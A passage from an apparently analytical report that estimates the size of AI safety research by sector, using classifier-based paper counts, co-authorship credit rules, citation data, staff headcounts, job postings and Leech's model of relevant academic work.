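| 8.3% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.1% |

A small false-positive rate distorts the 2% figure far more than the 8.3% figure. It can also turn an underestimate into an overestimate. A classifier with 80% detection and a 1% false-positive rate overstates safety's share when the true share is below about 4.8%, and understates it above that. It would make growth look slower than it was, because it would overstate the share in the early years and understate it in the later ones.

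That assumes the error rates stay the same, and they may not. In 2019, the language model in the conference study flagged nine of 2,701 papers, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. The rate may be higher in 2026, when many papers that aren't about safety discuss language models and use words such as "alignment". If the false-positive rate rises, safety research will appear to grow even if it hasn't.

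ETO's published test results support the illustrative 80% detection rate, since ETO measured 79.8%, but they don't provide a usable false-positive rate. ETO's documentation doesn't state one, and the reported scores imply a rate of about 13% on a test set where about 31% of papers were about safety. That rate is too high for AI research as a whole. If the classifier flagged 13% of all AI papers that aren't about safety, ETO would have found at least 13% of AI research to be about safety, but it found 3%. Putting 13% into the formula therefore gives an impossible negative share.

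This is because ETO's staff labelled articles that were likely to be relevant. Even the articles that weren't about safety were often closely related to it, and a classifier will mistake those for safety papers much more often than it will mistake papers on unrelated topics, such as translation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers the use of language models to label harmful online content, warns that error rates from a convenient test set can make both the estimated bias and its correction wrong. It recommends measuring error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the data being measured.

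For the whole AI literature, ETO's results establish only that the false-positive rate must be below about 3%. If we assume that 73.1% of flagged papers were really about safety there too, a rough guess is a false-positive rate of about 0.8% and a true safety share of about 2.7%. But this percentage, the classifier's precision, usually falls when safety papers are rarer, and it rises by an unknown amount because the ordinary papers in the whole literature are easier to tell apart from safety papers.

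Reading a modest number of papers would settle much of this. Researchers could randomly sample both the papers the classifier flagged and those it rejected, then have people label them without knowing which were which. Suppose again that the classifier flagged 2% of papers, and readers find that 130 of 200 flagged papers are about safety. Flagged papers then contribute 65% of 2%, or 1.3%, to the estimated share. If readers also find three safety papers among 1,000 rejected ones, missed papers add about 0.3%, for a total of about 1.6%.

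Three papers is too few for a precise estimate, though. That count is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%, which puts the true share between roughly 1.4% and 2.2%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected papers, so most of the extra reading should be of those.

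## Assigning papers to sectors

Safety papers are hard to divide among sectors because people at companies, universities and nonprofits often write them together. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted AI preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) by where their authors worked. Of the 28,370 preprints from 2025 that they could classify, 65% had only academic authors, 9% had only company authors and 26% had both. The company share of these preprints is therefore 9% if joint papers are credited to universities, or 35% if they are credited to companies.

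### One paper under each rule

Suppose three researchers at one university, one at an AI company and one at a nonprofit write a safety paper together. One of the university researchers, a doctoral student, ran most of the experiments and is the first author. The company researcher supervised the project and is the corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper.

| Rule | University | Company | Nonprofit | Company's share |
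|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, one credit per organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| One credit per author | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Fractional counting by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Fractional counting by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Square root of the author fraction | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Lead organisation, by first author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lead organisation, by corresponding author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

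The company's share ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the counting rule, partly because the rules measure different things. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) distinguishes participating in a paper, which an organisation either did or didn't do, from contributing to it, which is a matter of degree. The square-root rule is a compromise between the two.

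Full counting favours organisations that spread their people over many papers. Egghe and Rousseau compare an institution that has three authors on a single five-author paper with one that has one author on each of three five-author papers. Fractional counting by author gives both institutions 0.6, but full counting gives the first institution one credit and the second three. A company whose researchers each advise several outside projects will look much bigger under full counting than under fractional counting.

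Another easy mistake is to add up organisations' full counts to get a sector total, which can count the same paper more than once. If the three academics in the example came from three different universities, the university sector would get three credits for one paper.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, generally prefer to divide credit by author or by listed address. They argue against dividing it by organisation because a paper with nine authors from one place and one from another would give each place half the credit. For a split by sector, dividing credit by author also ensures that every paper adds exactly one credit to the total. However, this method gives equal credit to a student who ran all the experiments and a colleague who commented on a draft.

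Giving all the credit to the first author avoids that problem but ignores the other authors, and it makes no sense for papers that list authors alphabetically. Companies would also lose most of their credit for joint work. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences and found 1,919 with both academic and company authors, most of them led by academics.

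### Fellowships, dual affiliations and missing affiliations

Many newcomers write their first safety paper during a fellowship. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the 2026 conference study, treats a fellowship programme as the host organisation even if it appears only in a paper's acknowledgements. If the student in the example had done the work at MATS, a nonprofit programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, the lead credit could move from the university to a nonprofit even with the same author list. That is defensible if MATS hosted and supervised the work, but less so if the student's department did. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, so anyone making an estimate has to decide whether to count its fellows as company researchers.

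Authors with two employers cause a similar problem. Waltman and van Eck divide such an author's credit equally between the two. Strauss and colleagues, who compared five companies with six universities, gave each author a single affiliation and chose one of those 11 institutions whenever they could. If one of the three academics in the example also works part time for the company, splitting that person's credit gives the university 0.5 and the company 0.3. If the company is on the list of 11 and the university isn't, Strauss and colleagues' rule gives the university and the company 0.4 each, which is double the 0.2 the company would get without the part-time job.

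Existing datasets often have no separate category for nonprofits or government bodies. Yamauchi and Katsurai took most organisations' types from a public registry with eight categories and counted everything except companies as academic. When the listed affiliations were unclear, Maganur and Kejriwal instructed a language model to check authors' email addresses and treat .gov as academic and .ai as industry. A safety nonprofit with an .ai address could therefore be counted as academic in the first study and as industry in the second. This matters for AI safety, where nonprofits do a lot of the work, though it may not matter much for AI research in general.

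Some papers have no usable affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't assign 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025, or 37%, to a sector. They read a random 50 of these and judged that 62% were academic and 30% were joint, which leaves 8% from companies alone.

Leaving out papers that can't be assigned to a sector can change the direction of a trend. Among preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal could assign, the share with a company author fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. If the remaining preprints are split in the proportions found by hand-checking samples of 50, the share instead rises from about 35% to 36%. The samples are too small to show which trend is right.

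The gaps can also affect one organisation far more than others. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that the OpenAlex catalogue sometimes listed no affiliations for a paper. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website.

### Appearing on a paper and leading it

In the 2026 conference study *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the counts depend heavily on the rule. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the study credits each paper only to the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. DeepMind led 39% of the papers it appears on. The study attributes the difference to company researchers who co-author and mentor work led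 outside their companies.

A program searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention, and chose the paper's lead organisation. For example, DeepMind would not be the lead organisation on a paper with one DeepMind researcher among university authors.

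The study describes its counts as a lower bound because it searched only for organisations on its list, and only on each paper's first page and in the first part of the acknowledgements. It could therefore miss a mentor thanked only in an appendix. It also couldn't retrieve 45 papers from 2026 whose titles had changed. It estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, so DeepMind's actual total may be closer to 119 than the 107 counted.

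The ranking by leadership is less reliable than the raw counts. According to a footnote, the study was deliberately lenient in naming organisations other than companies as leaders, so it credited Mila with leading some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. It didn't apply this looser standard to DeepMind and Anthropic, which could easily account for Mila's lead of four papers over DeepMind. Mila is also hard to assign to a sector, because it is a nonprofit whose professors mostly hold university posts.

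Even under full counting, the three companies' totals add up to only 232 papers, or 10% of the study's 2,328. The number of separate papers is lower, since some will have authors from more than one of the companies.

Fractional counting sometimes raises the companies' share. Under full counting, Strauss and colleagues have 795 safety and reliability papers for the universities and 383 for the companies, which gives the companies 33%. Fractional counting reduces these totals to 438 and 255, and the companies' share rises to 37%. University papers lost more credit to outside co-authors, but many of those co-authors probably worked at universities that the study didn't track, so a split by sector would have kept their credit in the university total.

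### Volume and citations

ETO uses full counting, and its figures for 2019–2024 show universities ahead by volume.

| Organisation | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |

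The ten companies with the most papers are these four plus Tencent (162), Alibaba (125), Meta (124), Bosch (93), Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). Together they have 1,787 papers, or 3.2% of the implied total of about 56,000 safety papers.

Universities didn't necessarily write the other 97%. The eight universities and research institutes in ETO's overall top ten have a combined 3,735 papers, under 7% of the total, because safety research in the broad sense is spread over a very large number of organisations. Counting another fifty smaller companies with 30 papers each would raise the companies' share to almost 6%. OpenAI and Anthropic are outside ETO's top ten companies, so ETO credits each with no more than 76 papers in six years. Double counting inflates the companies' share, because a paper by Google and Microsoft counts twice in the 1,787.

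Missing affiliations probably have a bigger effect. ETO includes papers without affiliations in its overall total but may not be able to credit them to a country or organisation. It doesn't state how many there are, but its country figures suggest there are many. The ten leading countries have at most 31,796 papers between them, since joint papers may be counted more than once. That leaves at least 24,500 papers. Japan is tenth with 931, so at least 27 more countries, nearly all publishing as much as Japan, would have to account for the rest, which seems unlikely. If a third of all the papers had no recorded organisation, the ten companies' share of the remainder would be 4.8%.

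Rankings based on these data are not very stable either. Google produced the most safety papers in ETO's figures for 2018–2023 but ranked seventh for 2019–2024. Google is unlikely to have fallen that far in one year, and it is more likely that ETO revised its affiliation data in between.

Google does much better than Carnegie Mellon on citations. Its 363 papers have about 72,000, while Carnegie Mellon's 646 have about 58,000. A third of Google's papers are among the most-cited 10% for their year, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

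Google's papers account for 42% of all citations to the ten companies' work. The other nine companies average 71 citations per paper, almost the same as Stanford, and IBM and Amazon are well below that. The citation counts therefore don't show that company papers in general have more influence.

The advantage is wider for the developers of the most capable models. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. But citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The study's data seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by almost three quarters.

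### How much of a company's own output is about safety

Sector totals don't show what share of each company's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, tried to measure this for three companies. It collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The study then fitted a smooth curve to each company's safety share over time.

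*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly and Anthropic's was clearly falling. It reports the results as curves with 90% confidence intervals, not as a single percentage for each company, and notes that the intervals overlap or nearly do. The intervals are wide because the samples are small. If half of OpenAI's 59 posts were about safety, a 90% interval for its overall share would run from about 39% to 61%. For a single year with six posts, three of them about safety, it would run from 15% to 85%.

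The comparison between companies has a more basic problem, because it sets blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic against entries in DeepMind's index of papers. The study's author thought that OpenAI was choosier than Anthropic about what it posted, and that DeepMind's index was a better guide to how researchers spent their time. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on scientific applications, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety even if it doesn't reduce the amount of safety research.

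Anthropic's decline, which the author found the most surprising result, is also doubtful. The study covered Anthropic's main research page but missed its separate alignment blog, and a commenter listed 15 examples of posts that appeared only there. Many were from 2025, so including them would raise the share in the period when it falls. The author agreed that a second version should add them. The author also suggested that Anthropic's safety work might not have shrunk, and that its product teams had started to publish more.

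### Research that companies don't publish

Another commenter argued that public data isn't enough to answer the question, because the leading companies publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects. Safety then makes up 60% of its publications but only 20% of its research. If a company instead published its capabilities work and kept its safety work private, its publications would understate the share of its research that goes to safety.

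Secrecy also affects the split between sectors. Suppose companies write 10% of published safety research, and everyone else publishes all of theirs. The companies' real share is then 18% if they publish half of their research, or 36% if they publish a fifth. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, and the proportion published probably differs between companies and between topics.

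Companies show signs of having become less open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking in 2018–2021. It suggests that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research. Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, including some universities, and fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that DeepMind might be holding research back for competitive reasons, and point to its shift from pure research towards products.

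Some company work is public but missing from the counts. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, although these often describe extensive safety testing. Other work never becomes a separate document. According to Semafor, technology companies would say that they build safety into their work. That may well be true, but it is hard to check, and a company could describe almost any engineering as safety work on that basis.

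### Greenblatt's objection

Even a complete list of papers with correct affiliations might be a poor measure of what each sector contributes. This argument came up in the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about Delaney and colleagues' study of 80 company papers. One commenter saw the small number as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the top companies, since outsiders might have published more than 80 papers on a single topic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that "counting the number of papers isn't going to be a good strategy."

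Greenblatt and the commenter agreed on which sector contributes more, but disagreed completely about whether paper counts are evidence for it. Greenblatt thought that research outside the companies looked competitive with research inside them, and had probably produced more safety progress in total after accounting for quality. This was a personal judgement from someone who works outside the companies, and the thread offers no data for it.

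The objection is right about contribution, because papers differ so much in value. Stein-Perlman adds that counts sometimes miss valuable work that isn't a paper. Citations help a little, but they also depend on fame and on how many people work on a topic. It would be better to have experienced researchers rate a random sample of papers from every sector with the authors' names removed. They would still recognise some of the best-known papers, and they might disagree about which agendas are worth pursuing.

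## Counting the people who work on safety

Counting people avoids having to judge papers. The usual method is to list every organisation that works on AI safety, estimate the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, and add them up.

### Adding up organisations

The people at small safety groups are fairly easy to count, because nearly everyone on the staff page works on safety. For a large company or a broad policy institute, the share of staff time that goes to safety is mostly a guess.

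McAleese (2025) used this method in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and estimated that 604 FTEs were doing technical safety work at 67 active organisations in September 2025. Another 500 or so did non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 49 organisations. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, to find organisations, and estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the fellowship programme, also shared data. The list covers organisations that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it, including work on both misuse and misalignment. A commenter asked for the rules for what counted as AI safety, but the post doesn't include any.

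The published tables don't quite match the totals. The technical table has 66 active organisations, though their FTEs do add up to 604, and the non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in individual entries.

Six organisations make up 35% of the technical total: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29). METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, Apart is a nonprofit research group, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Anyone with a few days to improve the count should start with these six, because an error of one half at Anthropic would change the total by 20 people, as much as missing four groups of five.

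### How fast the count has grown

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and the post gives growth of about 30% a year. That figure must be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year and so its percentage growth falls over time.

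The technical curve has a bigger problem, because the table has one staff figure per organisation and the curve uses it for every year since the organisation's founding. The curve therefore shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI in 2016. Farquhar, who asked people at the time, found three or four at DeepMind and at most one or two at OpenAI and Google Brain. Since the curve starts too high, the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year over the decade.

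Growth since 2022 is 26% a year if the count rose from 300 to 604 in three years. It is only 16% a year if the starting figure is 386, the total FTEs in the 2025 table at organisations that already existed in 2022. That total overstates the 2022 count if those organisations have since grown, but 300 is too low if the earlier list missed some of them.

### The technical count by sector

McAleese grouped organisations by research topic. Sorting the 66 active ones by sector instead gives nonprofits the largest share.

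| Sector | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 163 | 27% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, Goodfire 29 |
| Universities | 17 | 136 | 23% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Nonprofits | 32 | 254 | 42% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Governments | 2 | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

Of the 163 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at companies, 90 are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 73 are at smaller firms such as Goodfire and Conjecture. On these figures, the four big developers do about 15% of technical safety work.

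Some assignments are doubtful but too small to change the split much. Universities include Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (5) and ACS (5), a research group at Charles University in Prague. Nonprofits include Stephen Byrnes, an individual researcher with his own row in the table. The other government entry is ARIA, a British agency that has one FTE and mainly funds other people's research.

MATS (20), Constellation (18) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10) matter more. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes MATS as a fellowship and the other two as coworking and event spaces. Some people who work there may belong to other organisations in the table, and some staff presumably run programmes and buildings. Removing all three would leave the nonprofits with 206 of 556 FTEs, or 37%.

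Four of the companies, Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI, are in the table's "AI security" category and have 15 FTEs between them. Defining safety to exclude deliberate attacks would remove these four and lower the companies' share to 25%.

None of these changes would put another sector ahead of the nonprofits, but the list may favour them. Organisations founded since 2023 account for half of the nonprofit FTEs and only 6% of the university FTEs. Part of that difference must be real, since METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, are both new and fairly large. But new nonprofits are also easier to find, because they usually have a name, a website and a staff page that mention AI safety, while a professor who moves an existing group into safety research may change nothing that a search would find.

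### What people inside the organisations corrected

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, told McAleese that the figure of 10 for the centre was a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. That correction raises the universities' share only from 22.5% to 23.5%. If the counts for all university groups were too low by the same proportion, universities would have about 245 FTEs and 34% of the total. One centre is too little evidence for such a large adjustment, but it does show that an outsider's count based on a website can be far off.

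The same commenter argued that the post counts people at AI safety organisations, which includes some staff who work on other things and leaves out people who work on safety full time at organisations without a safety label, including many academics. The commenter expected the second group to be larger, and McAleese agreed that the number was a proxy for the size of the field. Coverage of Chinese groups is another gap, as the technical table lists only Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

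Another suggested correction would lower the count. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where staff study AI from many angles, including ethics and the humanities. A commenter who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of those, or about six, were relevant to the governance of transformative AI. The commenter expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed at 15 FTEs. McAleese replied that these figures were based on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on safety, and that some might be too high.

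The non-technical total also includes many people who don't do research. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, has 50 of the 489 FTEs, and Pause AI, a protest group, has 20. The table puts 161 FTEs in research, 223 in governance and 79 in advocacy, with the rest mostly in forecasting. Some of the governance organisations do publish research, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40 FTEs, but adding the two tables together still wouldn't give a count of 1,100 safety researchers.

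### Olson's count of company staff

A count of fifteen technical safety researchers at OpenAI looks low for a company with thousands of employees. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published "a rough estimate" of staffing in safety-oriented roles in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate is that about 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

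McAleese's technical table lists 85 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for the first three companies and has no entry for xAI. Replacing the 85 with 373 raises the company total from 163 to 451 and the total for the whole field from 604 to 892. The companies' share of technical safety staff then rises from 27% to 51%, and the nonprofits' share falls from 42% to 28%.

Most of the increase comes from OpenAI. According to Mentat, OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. The earlier table has 15 for OpenAI and 70 for the other two. The new figure is about 13 times as high for OpenAI and less than two and a half times as high for the other two. Six months of hiring could explain some of the difference for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it's hard to believe that it explains the difference for OpenAI.

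A wider definition is the more likely explanation. Mentat notes that the column has no definition of "safety role" or description of the counting method, and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, while trust-and-safety staff deal with harmful use of a product. A company can reasonably call all of these people safety staff, but many of them don't do safety research. Policy staff alone can't account for the difference, because the non-technical table has only ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind.

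Companies would pass the nonprofits' 254 FTEs if at least 177 of Olson's 373, or 47%, did technical safety research, since the other company entries in the technical table add up to 78 FTEs. It is unclear from the published numbers whether that many did. A list of teams and job titles from each company would probably settle this, and would also help convert staff counts into spending estimates.

The 3.4% is even harder to interpret than the 373. It is safety staff as a share of everyone the companies employ, including salespeople and lawyers, so it isn't safety's share of research. It can also fall while safety research is growing. Mentat notes a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. To take round numbers, if OpenAI grew from 4,000 to 8,000 people and its safety staff grew from 200 to 300, the safety share would drop from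 5% to 3.75%.

### What job postings can show

Companies keep their staff lists private, but they advertise their vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson's study for the research group Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), covers open roles at four frontier AI companies in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

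The study doesn't separate safety from other research, so it can't be used to check the 3.4%, but it does give a rough sense of scale. OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and about 50 in research. Even if all 50 were safety jobs, safety research would be only 7% of OpenAI's openings. Safety work outside the research category, such as policy or security engineering, could add to that.

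Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires, one or none. Counting postings would also miss a well-staffed safety team with no vacancies, and could make a team that keeps losing people look as if it were expanding.

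Job postings are better for tracking one company over time. A researcher could save the company's listings every month, read the descriptions for safety duties, and see whether those roles are becoming more common. But the share of openings that are for research can fall because a company is hiring more salespeople, even if it advertises as many research jobs as before.

### Staff at government institutes

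Farquhar's tally for 2014–2016 had no line for governments, but they now employ enough people to affect the split. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff according to its website, which lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in all. Although these figures differ slightly, both suggest that the 2025 table's estimate of 50 technical FTEs is too low for 2026. The institute may have grown since September 2025, or the original estimate may have been low.

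The New York Times reports that the institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies, so counting its papers would underestimate its work.

The next table adds the corrections to the technical count one after another. The last row uses 100 technical staff for the British institute and 18 for the Berkeley centre.

| Version | Companies | Universities | Nonprofits | Governments | Total |
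|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, sorted by sector | 163 (27%) | 136 (23%) | 254 (42%) | 51 (8%) | 604 |
| With Olson's company figure | 451 (51%) | 136 (15%) | 254 (28%) | 51 (6%) | 892 |
| With the British and Berkeley corrections too | 451 (47%) | 144 (15%) | 254 (27%) | 101 (11%) | 950 |

The last row is more up to date than the first but not clearly more accurate, because it combines a broad count for four companies with narrower counts for almost everyone else. It also misses growth at most of the nonprofits and university groups, which nobody has recounted since 2025. Companies probably employ between a quarter and a half of the people in technical safety work at known organisations, though the upper end depends on a broad definition of safety staff.

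The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed similar institutes, but the technical table includes none of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is smaller than the British institute, appears only in the non-technical table, with 10 FTEs. If that centre and the seven other institutes each had 10 technical staff, governments would have 181 of 1,030 FTEs, or 18%. These staffing numbers are made up for illustration, but several small omissions can noticeably change the share of the smallest sector.

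### How large the whole field might be

The technical and non-technical counts add up to 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says this is probably an underestimate because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. For comparison, it notes that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

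The article doesn't give the basis for its estimate of "a few thousand", and the scope is wide. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same estimate for people working on major AI risks, but adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power. Neither article divides the people between technical and policy work, or between sectors. The estimate suggests that 1,100 may be too low, but it can't replace any row in the table.

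Later figures are not always independent of earlier ones. 80,000 Hours' 2026 fieldbuilding guide puts the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI at over a thousand by 2025, but its footnote shows that this figure comes from McAleese, so it has the same gaps.

The guide's one piece of separate evidence comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot's former students would make up about 90% of it, which is implausible for courses that began in 2021. Either the field has well over 1,100 people or BlueDot uses a looser definition of an AI safety role, and probably both are true.

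Short fellowships make the current total even harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, which support newcomers to the field, estimate about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish that year. If each of the 2,000 research fellows worked full time for three months, they would contribute 500 FTEs, not far below the total technical count for 2025. The actual contribution would be lower if many fellows were also studying or working another job.

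The 2025 table lists 20 FTEs for MATS without specifying whether these are staff, fellows or both. Anyone making a new count would have to decide which of these to include for every programme, and avoid counting a doctoral student twice, at the nonprofit that runs the fellowship and at the student's university.

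## Counting university research that does not call itself safety

A computer scientist who makes image classifiers more reliable or proves limits on what a neural network can do may never use the phrase "AI safety". Headcounts that start from a list of safety organisations usually leave such people out. If enough of their work is relevant to the risks of advanced AI, universities' share of technical safety work is well above the 23% reported in the 2025 headcount.

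### Why organisation lists miss academics

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted people working to reduce existential risk. It drew on staff pages, people inside the organisations, and bylines on posts and papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work. The largest category in its technical table, with 80 of the 277 people, was Alignment Forum authors who worked at none of the listed organisations. A professor who studies robustness but never posted there would probably not be counted.

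The 2025 list has a similar gap. Ben Plaut, the researcher who corrected its figure for the Berkeley centre, also suggested looking at "Responsible AI" programmes such as one at Carnegie Mellon, depending on the definition of safety. McAleese replied by describing a language-model researcher who spends part of the year on ordinary benchmarks and part on new alignment methods. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* leaves that person out completely, though counting them as half an FTE might be about right.

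A group can also get onto the list because of its name. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is the largest university entry in the 2025 table. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, used it as an example of academic work that is relevant to long-term safety but never mentions alignment or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A group doing the same research as control theory would probably not be counted.

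Some academics had reasons to avoid the safety label. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Transformer also reports a complaint from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. If the complaint is fair, safety organisations now get credit for some research that academics had already done.

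### Leech's model

Leech tried to estimate how much relevant work the lists leave out. The model judges research by its content, so anything that helps solve the problem of controlling an AGI counts, whatever the researcher's motive. It starts with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who Leech estimated were working on AI, and calculates what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

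- C is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- S is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first term covers people who are trying to make AI work better and improve its safety in the process. Leech's example is robustness, because a system that noise can reliably break is both unsafe and not very useful. The second term covers people who are deliberately making current systems safer.

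Leech put guesses for all four parameters in an online model and invited readers to change them. For illustration, suppose that C is 0.85, S is 0.05, and CS and SL are both 0.1:

(0.85 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0085 + 0.005 = 0.0135

So 1.35% of the work is relevant. With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 1,215 people working full time on relevant research. The figure adds together small parts of many people's work, so nobody could list the 1,215 by name. About 63% of the total comes from the first term, so most of this uncounted safety research is capabilities research.

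Leech then assumed that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at AGI safety, which leaves the equivalent of 243 people. A 95% discount would leave about 61. Leech wanted a lower bound, so he deliberately chose a harsh discount of 80% and left out companies, academics in other subjects, and the benefits of senior researchers who can train students and influence policy.

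For comparison, Leech cited a review of 2019 safety research that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to the effective altruism movement. In another count from 2020, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and Leech knew 37 of them to be full time. The academic contribution is therefore about twice the size of the dedicated field after an 80% discount, and about half its size after a 95% discount.

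### The parameters that move the result most

Doubling SL doubles the result because SL appears in both terms. Raising the discount from 80% to 90% halves the result. Doubling CS raises it by only 63%, and doubling S by 37%. Using 84,000 or 103,000 academics instead of 90,000 changes the result little, giving 227 or 278 people after the discount.

| Change from the illustrative values | Relevant share | People | After the discount |
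|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 1,215 | 243 |
| S = 0.03 | 1.15% | 1,035 | 207 |
| S = 0.125 | 2.1% | 1,890 | 378 |
| CS = 0.2 | 2.2% | 1,980 | 396 |
| SL = 0.01 | 0.135% | 122 | 24 |
| SL = 0.5 | 6.75% | 6,075 | 1,215 |
| Discount of 10% | 1.35% | 1,215 | 1,094 |
| Discount of 98% | 1.35% | 1,215 | 24 |

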